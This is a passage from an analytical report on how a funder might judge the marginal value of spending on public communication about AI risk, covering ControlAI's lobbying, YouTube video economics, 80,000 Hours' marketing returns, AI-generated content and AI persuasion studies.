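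Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, or about 150,000 for each of the 535 members. ControlAI says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in the United States, which would be about 365 per member if they all went to Congress. Noveck's total includes requests for tours, so AI messages make up a larger share of mail about policy than of all mail. Still, the 2,000 emails from Siliconversations viewers would come to fewer than four per member, unless the viewers were concentrated in a few districts.

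The British figures connect messages with results more directly. By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. lgonza reports that British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 of those signatures, or roughly one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the other signatures followed direct briefings. About half of the briefed lawmakers who had not already supported the campaign signed. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which also commented on their draft. They therefore had a reason to judge the campaign generously, so their modest estimate for the emails is more credible than their praise for the campaign as a whole.

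Suppose 80,000 of the funder's viewers live in Britain. If 0.5% of them each sent an email, that would make 400 emails, probably too few for one signature. If 2.5% did, that would make 2,000, enough for one or two. About three policy advisers worked for 16 months to get the 115 to 120 signatures that didn't come from emails. Assuming an adviser costs $150,000 a year, $100,000 pays for eight months of work, or about 20 signatures at the same pace. The next 20 may be harder to get, since the most sympathetic lawmakers probably signed early. The calculation also leaves out office costs and anything else the video achieves. But for a funder who mainly wants signatures, briefings look like a much better use of the money.

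Large letter-writing campaigns have sometimes contributed to legislation. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, described by lgonza, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change from 2005. In support, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. A coalition of more than 100 organisations backed the campaign, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem. Greenpeace's 2023 door-knocking campaign had more difficulty getting supporters to contact politicians. It collected 223,737 pledges from voters but generated only 10,315 emails to candidates.

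### ControlAI's influence on legislation

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the organisation "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords and led to hearings in the Canadian parliament. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, that would have let ministers shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency. The AI incidents of summer 2026 can't explain these events, which happened earlier. The events are reasonable evidence that ControlAI got lawmakers' attention, but they don't show that its videos did, because ControlAI was also briefing lawmakers in person throughout.

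Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government opposed it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The article also reported that the government had rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch".

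By September there was also an obvious rival explanation for lawmakers' interest. Miotti, the head of ControlAI, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that after the summer's AI incidents, a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up". A funder therefore shouldn't attribute that interest to ControlAI's videos. It is plausible that the incidents created the interest and ControlAI already had a bill ready.

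US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence in late September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reported that both had gone to committees and neither had become law. Miotti says ControlAI had shared its draft with congressional offices of both parties, but that doesn't show how much of the draft ended up in either bill.

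The midterm elections in November are better evidence that AI now affects votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the government. The poll also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of noise or electricity bills. ControlAI doesn't support a moratorium on data centres, so a voter who wants one wasn't necessarily persuaded by its message.

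By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. A strong bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin points out that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He expects that to be hard unless concern rises further. This gives a funder some reason to pay for more communication, although incidents and elections may raise concern far more than a video she funded would.

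### A full measurement, from broadcast to outcome

A trial in Burkina Faso shows how much work it takes to trace a media campaign's effects through to its final goal. From 2012 to 2015, the nonprofit Development Media International broadcast messages on local radio encouraging parents to get treatment for sick children, among other things. One-minute spots ran about ten times a day, alongside long interactive programmes. Researchers randomly chose seven areas to receive the broadcasts and compared them with seven that did not. *Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival in Burkina Faso* (Sarrassat et al., 2018) reports the results.

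The researchers surveyed families about what they had heard and done, and collected clinics' records so they didn't have to rely on parents' memories. In the first year, the campaign increased clinic visits by children under five by an estimated 35%. The researchers also measured child deaths, which the campaign ultimately aimed to reduce, and found no detectable effect. Deaths had fallen steeply in both groups, and with only 14 areas the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 20% or more. A separate analysis used a model to estimate from the extra clinic visits that the campaign had saved about 3,000 lives. That may be right, but it depends on how much good the model assumes each visit did.

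An equivalent trial for AI risk would have to measure outcomes that come before human extinction, since extinction rates can't be compared between districts. The last outcome a funder could measure is probably what legislators sign, sponsor or vote for. She can't control where YouTube recommends a video, but she could pay to promote it in randomly chosen districts and compare viewing, emails and legislators' actions there with those in the remaining districts.

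ControlAI could test part of this chain at almost no cost. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, and about a quarter are British, or about 77 for each of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. It could randomly choose half of the MPs who haven't signed its statement, ask only their constituents to email them for the first few months, and count how many MPs in each half sign. It could then use the unique links in its videos to measure how many of those emails each video adds.

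## Moving from average to marginal value

The same average, such as a figure for viewer-minutes per dollar, is compatible with very different results for the funder's next $100,000.

Suppose communication about AI risk to one audience has cost $1 million so far and has made 100,000 people concerned, an average of 10,000 per $100,000. What the next $100,000 achieves depends on the response curve, which relates total spending *x* to its total effect *V*. The slope of the curve is the marginal value. Three shapes are worth considering:

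- A logarithmic curve, *V* = *A* × ln(1 + *x*/*b*), has the slope *A*/(*b* + *x*). Each dollar adds less than the one before, but never nothing. Once spending is much larger than *b*, doubling it roughly halves the value of the next dollar.
- A curve that levels off, *V* = *K* × (1 − e^(−*x*/*c*)), has the slope (*K* − *V*)/*c*. *K* is the ceiling, such as the number of people in the audience who could ever be persuaded, and the next dollar is worth less the closer the total gets to it. Unique reach behaves this way if views fall on an audience at random. When 90% of people have already seen a video on the topic, only one view in ten reaches someone new.
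- An S-shaped curve, such as *V* = *K* × *x*⁴/(*k*⁴ + *x*⁴), is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Here *k* is the spending that achieves half of the maximum, and the steepest point comes at about 0.88*k*. Politicians might respond like this if they ignore an issue until enough voters raise it.

The table uses invented values of *b*, *K* and *k*, chosen so that every curve passes through the point where $1 million has been spent and 100,000 people are concerned.

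| Response curve | People added by the next $100,000 | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10,000 | The same |
| Logarithmic, *b* = $100,000 | 3,600 | About a third |
| Levels off at 110,000 people | 2,100 | About a fifth |
| S-shaped, *k* = $500,000 | 1,900 | About a fifth |
| S-shaped, *k* = $2 million | 42,500 | More than four times |

A funder who knows only the average can't tell these rows apart. Fundraisers are most tempted to claim the last row, because any campaign with few results for its spending can say it is just short of the threshold. On that curve, the first $100,000 would have persuaded about 11 people. Before accepting such a claim, the funder should look for signs that results per dollar have been rising and ask who will pay for the remaining spending needed to reach the threshold.

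Returns can diminish because the same person watches more minutes, because several channels share an audience, or because everyone repeats the same message. Each of these causes requires a different correction.

### More minutes from the same viewer

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* quotes a dispute between Michael Dickens and Marcus Abramovitch about the first of these. Dickens suspects that the 100th minute a viewer watches "probably matters far less than the 1st". If so, counting viewer-minutes overrates long videos and channels with a devoted audience. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long, and told Dickens to compare that with a 100-minute podcast or a 1,000-minute book. He accepts that value per minute falls, but thinks it falls so slowly that counting minutes is a fair approximation.

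Another reader gave them a useful test. He said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he was fairly sure he would take 5 or 6 million hour-long viewings over the 100 million short ones. Suppose the value of watching *m* minutes is *m* to the power *a*, and Abramovitch is indifferent at 5 million. Then 100 × 2^*a* = 5 × 60^*a*, which gives *a* = 0.88. Dickens thought the logarithm of minutes felt about right. With ln(1 + *m*), which avoids negative values for very short videos, the two positions come out like this:

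| | Abramovitch, *m*^0.88 | Dickens, ln(1 + *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour compared with two minutes | 20 times | 3.7 times |
| Hour-long viewings worth 100 million two-minute ones | 5 million | 27 million |
| Value of the 100th minute compared with the first | About 1/2 | About 1/70 |

The last row matters most for a grant to an established podcast. If its regular listeners have already heard 100 minutes on AI risk, the two formulas give values for another minute that differ by a factor of about 35.

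Advertising revenue is weak evidence of how much more a longer video is worth. Drew Spartz's 40-minute video earned 1.75 times as much per view as his 10-minute one. If every viewer had watched to the end, Dickens's formula would predict a ratio of about 1.5 and Abramovitch's about 3.4. But Spartz attributes the difference to YouTube showing more advertisements in longer videos, which has little to do with how much viewers learn.

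Abramovitch's argument from books and podcasts is also weaker than it looks, because people who finish a book on AI risk were probably already interested in the subject. But he may be right about career changes, the outcome he cares about most. He says people often engage with effective altruism for one to three years before making a significant career change. If a change needs that much exposure, an individual viewer's response is S-shaped, and the 100th minute could be worth more than the first. Dickens's curve seems more plausible for simple awareness, since a person can learn only once that some scientists fear extinction. The funder should therefore decide which outcome she wants before she chooses a curve.

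### Channels that share an audience

Suppose two channels have a million viewers each, and 60% of each channel's viewers also watch the other. Together they reach 1.4 million different people, because 600,000 watch both. If each channel costs $100,000 a year, each reaches 10 people per dollar on its own, and together they average 7. A funder who already supports one channel would reach only 400,000 more people by funding the other, or 4 per dollar.

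The 600,000 shared viewers may still gain something. If a second exposure is worth a quarter of a first, the second channel is worth 400,000 + 0.25 × 600,000 = 550,000 first exposures.

"Overlap by 60%" can also mean that 60% of the combined audience watches both channels. In that case the channels share 750,000 viewers and the second adds only 250,000. When channels differ in size, the percentage also depends on which channel's audience is the denominator. If 60,000 people watch both a channel with 100,000 viewers and one with a million, the overlap is 60% of the small audience and 6% of the large one. A funder considering the small channel needs the 60% figure.

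When there are many existing channels, comparing them with an applicant's channel one at a time can't establish how many of the applicant's viewers are new. If 60% of those viewers watch one existing channel and 60% watch another, the share who watch neither could be anything from zero to 40%. It would be close to 40% if the same enthusiasts watch everything, which is Trazzi's impression of AI safety viewers on YouTube. In that case, a tenth channel with the usual audience would lose little more to overlap than a third, because overlap with the first two channels would already account for most of the loss.

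Dickens suggested a rough correction that needs only public view counts. If a channel routinely gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the correction treats the extra 90,000 as new people and discounts the rest. It can still overstate new reach, because some of the 90,000 may know the subject from other channels. YouTube's figures on subscribers and non-subscribers have the same weakness.

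A funder who corrects for overlap and also for viewers who already agree, as in the estimates of belief change, may discount the same people twice. People who have watched other AI safety channels are often already concerned. Suppose 60% of viewers have seen similar videos and 60% are already concerned. Multiplying the remaining shares, 0.4 by 0.4, leaves 16% of the audience to persuade, but if the two groups are identical, the right figure is 40%.

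### A fifth version of the same story

Trazzi thinks people need a lot of repeated exposure to fully understand the arguments about AI safety. He also thinks original work deserves a higher score than another retelling. These views are compatible if viewers learn more from seeing the arguments in a new form than from seeing the same story again.

Trazzi's example of original work is *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligence. Shepherd wrote the screenplay, and the film won a contest run by FLI. Trazzi believes it cost less than $20,000, and it had about 500,000 views when he wrote. If viewers watched a third of it on average, that is 4.5 million viewer-minutes, or at least 225 per dollar. This is more than the Grok video achieved, although the $20,000 probably leaves out some of Shepherd's time.

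Trazzi describes someone who, like him, has watched five videos about the AI 2027 scenario and then watches *Writing Doom* once. He expects the film to change that person's mind much more than the average of the five videos. He is probably right that it would do more than the fifth video, but exceeding the average is harder. Suppose the five videos were worth 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 to this viewer, for an average of 4.2. A film worth 4 would fall just short of the average but still be worth four times as much as the fifth video. The relevant comparison for a funder is between the film and a sixth video about the scenario.

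He proposes two additional factors for the QAVM study's quality scores, *Qn* for neglectedness and *Qo* for originality:

quality-adjusted views = views × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm* × successful calls to action per view × *Qn* × *Qo*

*Qn* is higher for work that relieves a bottleneck. Trazzi divides the field into people who come up with ideas worth spreading, such as the AI 2027 scenario, and people who amplify them through podcasts, clips and explainers. Another amplifier adds little if everyone is already amplifying the same few ideas, but is badly needed when nobody has explained a good new idea to the public. *Qo* is higher for work that adds an idea or a new way of presenting one.

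Trazzi gives no scale for originality or neglectedness, so two evaluators could score the same film very differently. The factors also overlap, because a new idea is almost always neglected. If a funder doubles the score of *Writing Doom* for originality and doubles it again because nobody else is making such films, she has probably counted the same merit twice.

A larger problem is that *Qo* attaches originality to the video, when it depends on who is watching. To someone who has never heard of AI 2027, the fifth video about it is new. Trazzi recognises this in a note, where he suggests that a topic may be worth repeating for people on TikTok even if YouTube already has many creators covering it. A funder could build this into the score:

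*Qo* = 1 − *f* × (1 − *s*)

Here *f* is the share of viewers who have already encountered the idea, and *s* is the value of repeating it to them relative to a first exposure. If *s* is 0.25, a retelling scores 0.4 when 80% of the audience already know the story and 0.93 when 10% do. Because *f* already includes viewers who encountered the idea on other channels, this factor should replace the overlap correction for them.

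The funder can estimate *s* with a survey experiment. One group watches an AI 2027 video, a second watches two different AI 2027 videos, a third watches an AI 2027 video and *Writing Doom*, and a control group watches something unrelated. A month later, everyone answers the same questions. The second group's gain over the first measures the effect of repetition, and the third group's gain over the second measures what a different story adds. One film isn't enough to show whether originality helps in general, so she would want to test several.

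### Competition with other worries

AI risk also competes with other concerns for people's attention. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis from research on attitudes to climate change, worry about one threat leaves less for others. If this is true of AI risk, the response curve will flatten sooner in a year with a war or a recession, however good the videos are.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to media coverage all fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also cites evidence that worry about climate change decreases during armed conflicts, but describes the overall evidence that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that one concern displaces another, as mixed. One of the better tests, *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*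 (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021), surveyed a panel of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. It found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and participants rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

A rival hypothesis is that worry spreads from one risk to another. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* discusses both hypotheses and notes that earlier findings don't clearly favour either. If worry does spread, a frightening year could make people more receptive to a video on AI.

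The British result may not carry over to AI. By 2019, people had been hearing about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become an established public concern. Concern about AI causing extinction dropped ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, so other news may displace it more easily.

Even if people can worry about any number of things, they can't make all of them a priority. Jain's poll let voters name two top issues, so AI can rise on that measure only if something else falls. Legislators' time is also limited. A funder might therefore find that the videos she funds still raise concern at a reasonable price but barely improve AI's ranking among voters' priorities. She should estimate a separate curve for each effect.

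### A real margin at 80,000 Hours

There is little public evidence on what happens when an organisation in this field greatly increases its outreach spending. The best example is 80,000 Hours' marketing. 80,000 Hours reports that it spent about $120,000 on marketing in 2021 and gained 30,000 newsletter subscribers, or $4 each. In 2022 it spent $2.65 million and gained 167,000 subscribers, or about $16 each.

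The $4 figure was misleading even as an average, since many people would have subscribed in 2021 without any marketing. The added spending is more informative. An extra $2.53 million came with 137,000 more subscribers, or about $18 each. More than $1 million of the 2022 budget went on free books for people who signed up, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of the books' value comes from people reading them, so $18 somewhat overstates the price of a subscription alone.

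The last subscriber probably cost more than $18. Advertising researchers often measure response with an elasticity, the percentage by which results rise when spending rises by 1%. The marginal result per dollar is the average result per dollar multiplied by the elasticity. Spending at 80,000 Hours rose 22-fold and sign-ups rose 5.6-fold, which corresponds to a constant elasticity of about 0.55. The average subscriber in 2022 cost $16, so at that elasticity the last one cost about $29. This estimate is rough because it is fitted to only two points and depends heavily on the number of free sign-ups in 2021. Elasticities for established consumer brands are usually much lower, because most customers already know the product.

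In its account of the expansion, 80,000 Hours also reported that the people its marketing reached were, on almost all its measures, significantly less inclined towards its advice than people who had found it by other routes. It had expected this, and judged that enough promising people were arriving to justify the cost.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours concluded from an internal analysis that advertising was too expensive a way to reach its most promising users, although paid marketing had on average met or exceeded its expectations. It cut social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships but kept the book giveaway. This was sensible because activities within one marketing budget have different response curves. Money should move from the activity where the last dollar achieves least to the one where it achieves most, until the last dollar achieves the same in each.

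80,000 Hours named its cut in marketing as the primary cause of both slower newsletter growth in the second half of 2025 and fewer website visits. So the advertisements were still bringing in subscribers when it cut them, but the kind of user it most wanted had become too expensive to reach. A funder who watched only subscriber numbers would have thought the programme was succeeding and that cutting it was a mistake.

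80,000 Hours didn't publish the cost per promising user. It also changed its strategy to focus on advanced AI in the same year, which may have altered whom it counted as promising. The analysis may also have come too early for some users. 80,000 Hours has found that people take about two years on average to change their career plans after first hearing of it, and many of those who arrived in 2024 hadn't had that long.

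Any funder can check an organisation's total costs for a simpler warning sign, a rising average cost. When the average rises, the marginal cost must be above it. 80,000 Hours' spending per hour of engagement rose to about $18 between 2022 and 2024. Its yearly spending grew by $3.7 million and its yearly engagement by about 133,000 hours, or $28 for each added hour. The $28 figure has the same flaws as the $18 benchmark, but a funder who sees an applicant's average cost rising should ask what the newest spending bought.

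### One more video is one more draw

AI in Context's first two videos differ in too many ways to be read as a response curve. An hour of watching cost about four times as much for the second video, on Grok, as for the first, on AI 2027. But the Grok video had been online for three months less, involved higher crew and studio rates in the San Francisco Bay Area, and covered a different subject. 80,000 Hours also thinks people shared the AI 2027 video more, and 4% of that video's traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the Grok video. Viewers don't seem to have been growing tired of the subject, since they watched 35% of the Grok video on average and only 29% of the AI 2027 video.

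A few videos get enormous numbers of views and most get very few, so luck alone can explain why whatever follows a great success usually does worse, even if returns aren't diminishing.

How skewed the results are depends on which videos a researcher counts. *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to sample YouTube at random, like dialling random phone numbers. *How big is YouTube?*, a blog post about such a sample, puts the median video at 39 views. Other methods, such as searching by keyword or following recommendations, give higher figures because they generally turn up too many popular videos (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025, *One Platform, Four Languages*). *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) analysed a large crawl in which the median was 3,161 views, the mean was 65,125, and the most viewed 0.1% of videos accounted for about 27% of all views.

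A median of 39 views is too pessimistic for a funded creator, because YouTube includes many videos that weren't meant for the public, such as family birthdays and homework assignments. The 945 videos in *DataVista* (2026), which use data to explain something, are a closer comparison. Their median was about 5,349 views, 28.5% had more than 100,000, and 7% had more than a million. Some were new when they were counted, so the final numbers will be higher. But the videos also cover many subjects and include work by professional media organisations, so a new creator may do worse.

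Suppose the funder's next video is a draw from a distribution like this one. The shares come from *DataVista*, and the average views within each group are invented:

| Result | Chance | Average views | Contribution to the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, above 1 million | 7% | 2,000,000 | 140,000 |
| Moderate success, 100,000 to 1 million | 21.5% | 300,000 | 64,500 |
| Below 100,000 | 71.5% | 5,000 | 3,600 |

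The expected result for a single video is about 208,000 views, although nearly three quarters of attempts get fewer than half that many. Two thirds of the expected value comes from the 7% chance of a hit. A funder will undervalue the grant if she judges it by its most likely outcome and overvalue it if she judges it by AI in Context's videos. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one hit is 52%, and she would need 32 attempts to bring it above 90%.

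Ten videos at $10,000 each yield 0.7 hits on average, so a single $100,000 video would need a 70% chance of a hit to match them. But spending more on each video would be justified if, as Trazzi says, YouTube gives a video that is 10% better far more than 10% extra promotion. The AI 2027 video is consistent with this, but nobody has published results for enough expensive videos to show how often they succeed. The ten cheaper videos would also be less independent than the calculation assumes if one creator made them all on the same subject.

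YouTube's recommendations may add another threshold. *How big is YouTube?* notes that the site tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views. If a video has to attract some viewers before YouTube promotes it, a little advertising in the first week, or an announcement to an existing mailing list, could be worth far more than the same effort later. However, recommended videos have many views partly because YouTube recommended them, so this doesn't prove that buying the first 10,000 views would help.

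A creator's past results should move the funder's forecast according to how many there are. Dickens proposed a Bayesian adjustment, which gives more weight to a channel's own average as it publishes more videos. A simple version is:

forecast = *w* × the channel's average + (1 − *w*) × the average for similar videos, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *j*)

*n* is the number of videos the channel has published, and *j* is the number at which the funder would trust both averages equally. AI in Context's first two videos averaged 5.8 million views by December 2025. If *j* is 8, then *w* is 0.2, and the forecast for a third video is 0.2 × 5.8 million + 0.8 × 208,000, or about 1.3 million views. For a channel with 40 videos and the same average, the forecast would be about 4.9 million. The funder has to choose *j* by judgement, and it should be larger where results are more skewed, because a single hit can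 then account for most of a channel's average.

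## Adjusting for cheap production and AI-generated content

A creator can now use AI tools to script, narrate and animate a video in an afternoon. An applicant who once needed $100,000 for a video may now ask for $10,000. Whether the funder gets ten times the value per dollar depends on which costs have fallen and how many other people have the same tools.

### Research, production and distribution

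The cost of reaching a viewer includes research, production and distribution. Research means finding something worth saying and checking it. Production turns it into a finished video, and distribution gets people to see it through advertising, sponsorship or years of building an audience. AI tools have mainly made production cheaper.

The table shows an invented market in which videos on AI risk get 10 million views a year. At first there are 100 videos, which cost $20,000 each to make. Then production costs fall by 90%.

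| | Before | Only one creator has the tools | Everyone has the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Production | $14,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Distribution | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost of a video | $20,000 | $7,400 | $7,400 |
| Videos a year | 100 | 100 | 270 |
| Views per video | 100,000 | 100,000 | 37,000 |
| Views per dollar | 5 | 13.5 | 5 |

A creator who gets the tools before anyone else can get the usual 100,000 views for much less money. But if funders and advertisers are willing to pay 20 cents a view, new producers will keep entering until a view costs 20 cents again, which happens at about 270 videos.

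Total attention isn't completely fixed, because a new video can draw some people away from other subjects. If a tenth of its views come from those people and the rest are taken from other videos on AI risk, one more video in the crowded market adds 3,700 views at $2 each. Before the tools arrived, one more video would have added 10,000 views for $20,000, which is also $2 each.

Cheap production also lets the funder buy 13 videos instead of 5 with her $100,000, though this may not raise her chance of a hit. If each video has a 7% chance, 5 videos give her a 30% chance of at least one hit and 13 give her 61%. But if the audience still produces only 7 hits a year, now spread over 270 videos, each video's chance is 2.6%, and 13 videos give her a 29% chance of at least one hit.

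The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it gives good and bad videos the same number of views. If most of the new videos are poor and viewers avoid them, good channels will lose fewer views than the table shows. The funder can allow for competition by forecasting views from what similar videos got in the past six months, not from a channel's whole history.

For some of the best-known videos, filming and equipment were not the main cost. If AI tools had cut the direct costs of the AI 2027 video to zero, an hour of watching would still have cost 8 cents instead of 11, because the remaining 8 cents was staff time. AI might shorten the part of that time spent on editing, but 80,000 Hours describes scriptwriting as its biggest bottleneck.

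### How much AI-generated content people see

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful measurement of AI-generated text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for detection software's errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

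Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. They found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for pages solely in English. The lower figure is a raw count of the pages the detector flagged, and the two teams may also have used different thresholds, but the gap is so wide that a funder shouldn't rely heavily on either number. Bestvater and colleagues found AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center puts at 10–15% of the total.

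Much of this text is on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% of pages from the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but they suggest people see less AI-generated text than its share of pages implies.

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion video clips from text prompts in 2026. The estimate depends mostly on companies' own counts, and Grok Imagine alone accounts for 3.8 billion. The two services the researchers measured themselves produced about 133 million a year. These figures count clips made, many of which are probably seen only by the person who made them.

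Estimates of what viewers see are weaker. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem And How Marketers Can Compete* describes a test by Kapwing, a video-editing software company. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classified 104 of the first 500 Shorts (short vertical videos) as "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. A new account has no viewing history to shape its recommendations, so regular users may see more or less of this content.

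Kapwing also found 278 channels that published only slop and had 63 billion views in total. Shorts average 200 billion views a day, according to Storyboard18's *YouTube CEO Neal Mohan warns against ‘AI slop’*, so the channels' lifetime total equals less than eight hours of Shorts viewing.

Search Engine Journal also describes a peer-reviewed study that is closer to the funder's situation. Researchers screened more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok and identified 57 (5.3%) as AI-generated. They may have missed some convincing ones, but educational video doesn't seem to have filled up with slop as quickly as Shorts.

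Music offers a clearer comparison between what people upload and what they listen to. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads to the French streaming service on peak days in June, but only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. If that is still true, genuine listening to AI music could be less than half a percent of all streams. These are Deezer's own figures, and the company sells its detection software.

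AI-generated videos can still find a large audience when people are already interested in the topic. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that used synthetic presenters and AI-written scripts to exploit interest in the war in Ukraine. The next major AI incident could attract similar channels, so even a funded creator who publishes quickly might have to compete with hundreds of inaccurate videos.

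### What platforms do about mass production

*YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that YouTube allows AI-generated videos if they follow its rules. The rules on mass production mainly concern advertising revenue, which YouTube doesn't share with channels whose content is repetitive or mass-produced. YouTube renamed this category "inauthentic content" in July 2025. Its examples include videos that only read out text from websites or that repeat a template at scale. *YouTube, Yapay Zekâ ile Üretilen Birçok Video Türünün Para Kazanmasını Durduruyor*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports that YouTube also refuses revenue to channels where AI-generated characters give advice on critical subjects such as health or finance, though the videos can stay online.

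These rules constrain producers who depend on advertising, but a producer with a grant can largely ignore them. An applicant who proposes 500 AI-generated explainers from one template can still make them without advertising revenue. The videos may reach fewer people, though, because YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, also plans to reduce the visibility of low-quality AI content.

There is little evidence on whether such measures reduce the total reach of AI-generated video. In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion lifetime views, according to The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Those views were about 7% of the total Kapwing had counted, and similar channels could easily have gained the viewers. Deezer says AI music gets a small share of its streams because it keeps AI tracks out of recommendations. This is plausible, but a fair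 test would need a similar service that does recommend them.

The platforms also have reasons not to be too strict. According to Storyboard18, more than a million channels a day used YouTube's own AI tools in December. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about AI slop, argues that the major platforms fund slop through their payments to creators while building their own AI tools. So the funder should expect AI-generated competition to continue.

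The Next Web reports that YouTube's crackdown has also penalised creators who make everything themselves but never appear on camera. A funder considering an animated channel should check whether its views have dropped recently.

### People who can ask a chatbot

People who want to know why others worry about AI can ask a chatbot, get an answer at their level and follow up on whatever they didn't understand. Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Another basic explainer adds little for people who already look for answers this way.

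Public communication may add more for people who never ask a chatbot about AI risk. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) rated websites by how many of their main activities ChatGPT could help with. Most education sites rated high, while most social media and entertainment sites rated low. The ratings describe what a chatbot could do, and people may not have changed their habits to match. But the ratings fit the idea that a chatbot can more easily replace an article someone searched for than a video they came across while relaxing.

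To adjust for this, the funder can estimate the share of views that a chatbot wouldn't have replaced:

share remaining = 1 − (share of viewers looking for an answer × share of those who would have got it from a chatbot)

Suppose 70% of the viewers of a video called "What is AI alignment?" were searching for an explanation, and half of them would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The video then keeps 65% of its value. A video about the Hugging Face break-in keeps 95% if only 10% of its viewers were searching and half of those would otherwise have asked a chatbot. YouTube shows creators how many views came from search, so an applicant can reasonably estimate the share of viewers looking for an answer.

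How well a chatbot can substitute also depends on its accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) checked the factual claims that AI models made in conversations about British politics. Some models were more accurate on average than the people in the experiments, and others were far less so. But the researchers had told the models to persuade, and someone who asks a neutral question may get a more careful answer. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), cited in the same paper, found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

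These results don't show how well chatbots explain AI risk, but the funder can check that with a small test. She asks several popular chatbots the ten main questions her script answers, then has a researcher grade all the answers, including the script's, without knowing where each came from. If the chatbots do as well as the script, most of the video's value has to come from reaching people who would never have asked a chatbot.

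One reason to fund human explanations anyway is that AI companies have a stake in their chatbots' answers about AI risk. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will produce arguments for. A viewer who suspects this may prefer to hear about the risks from someone who doesn't sell AI.

### Persuasion by AI

Hackenburg and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on whether AI persuades better than people do. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

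| Who argued for the policy | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
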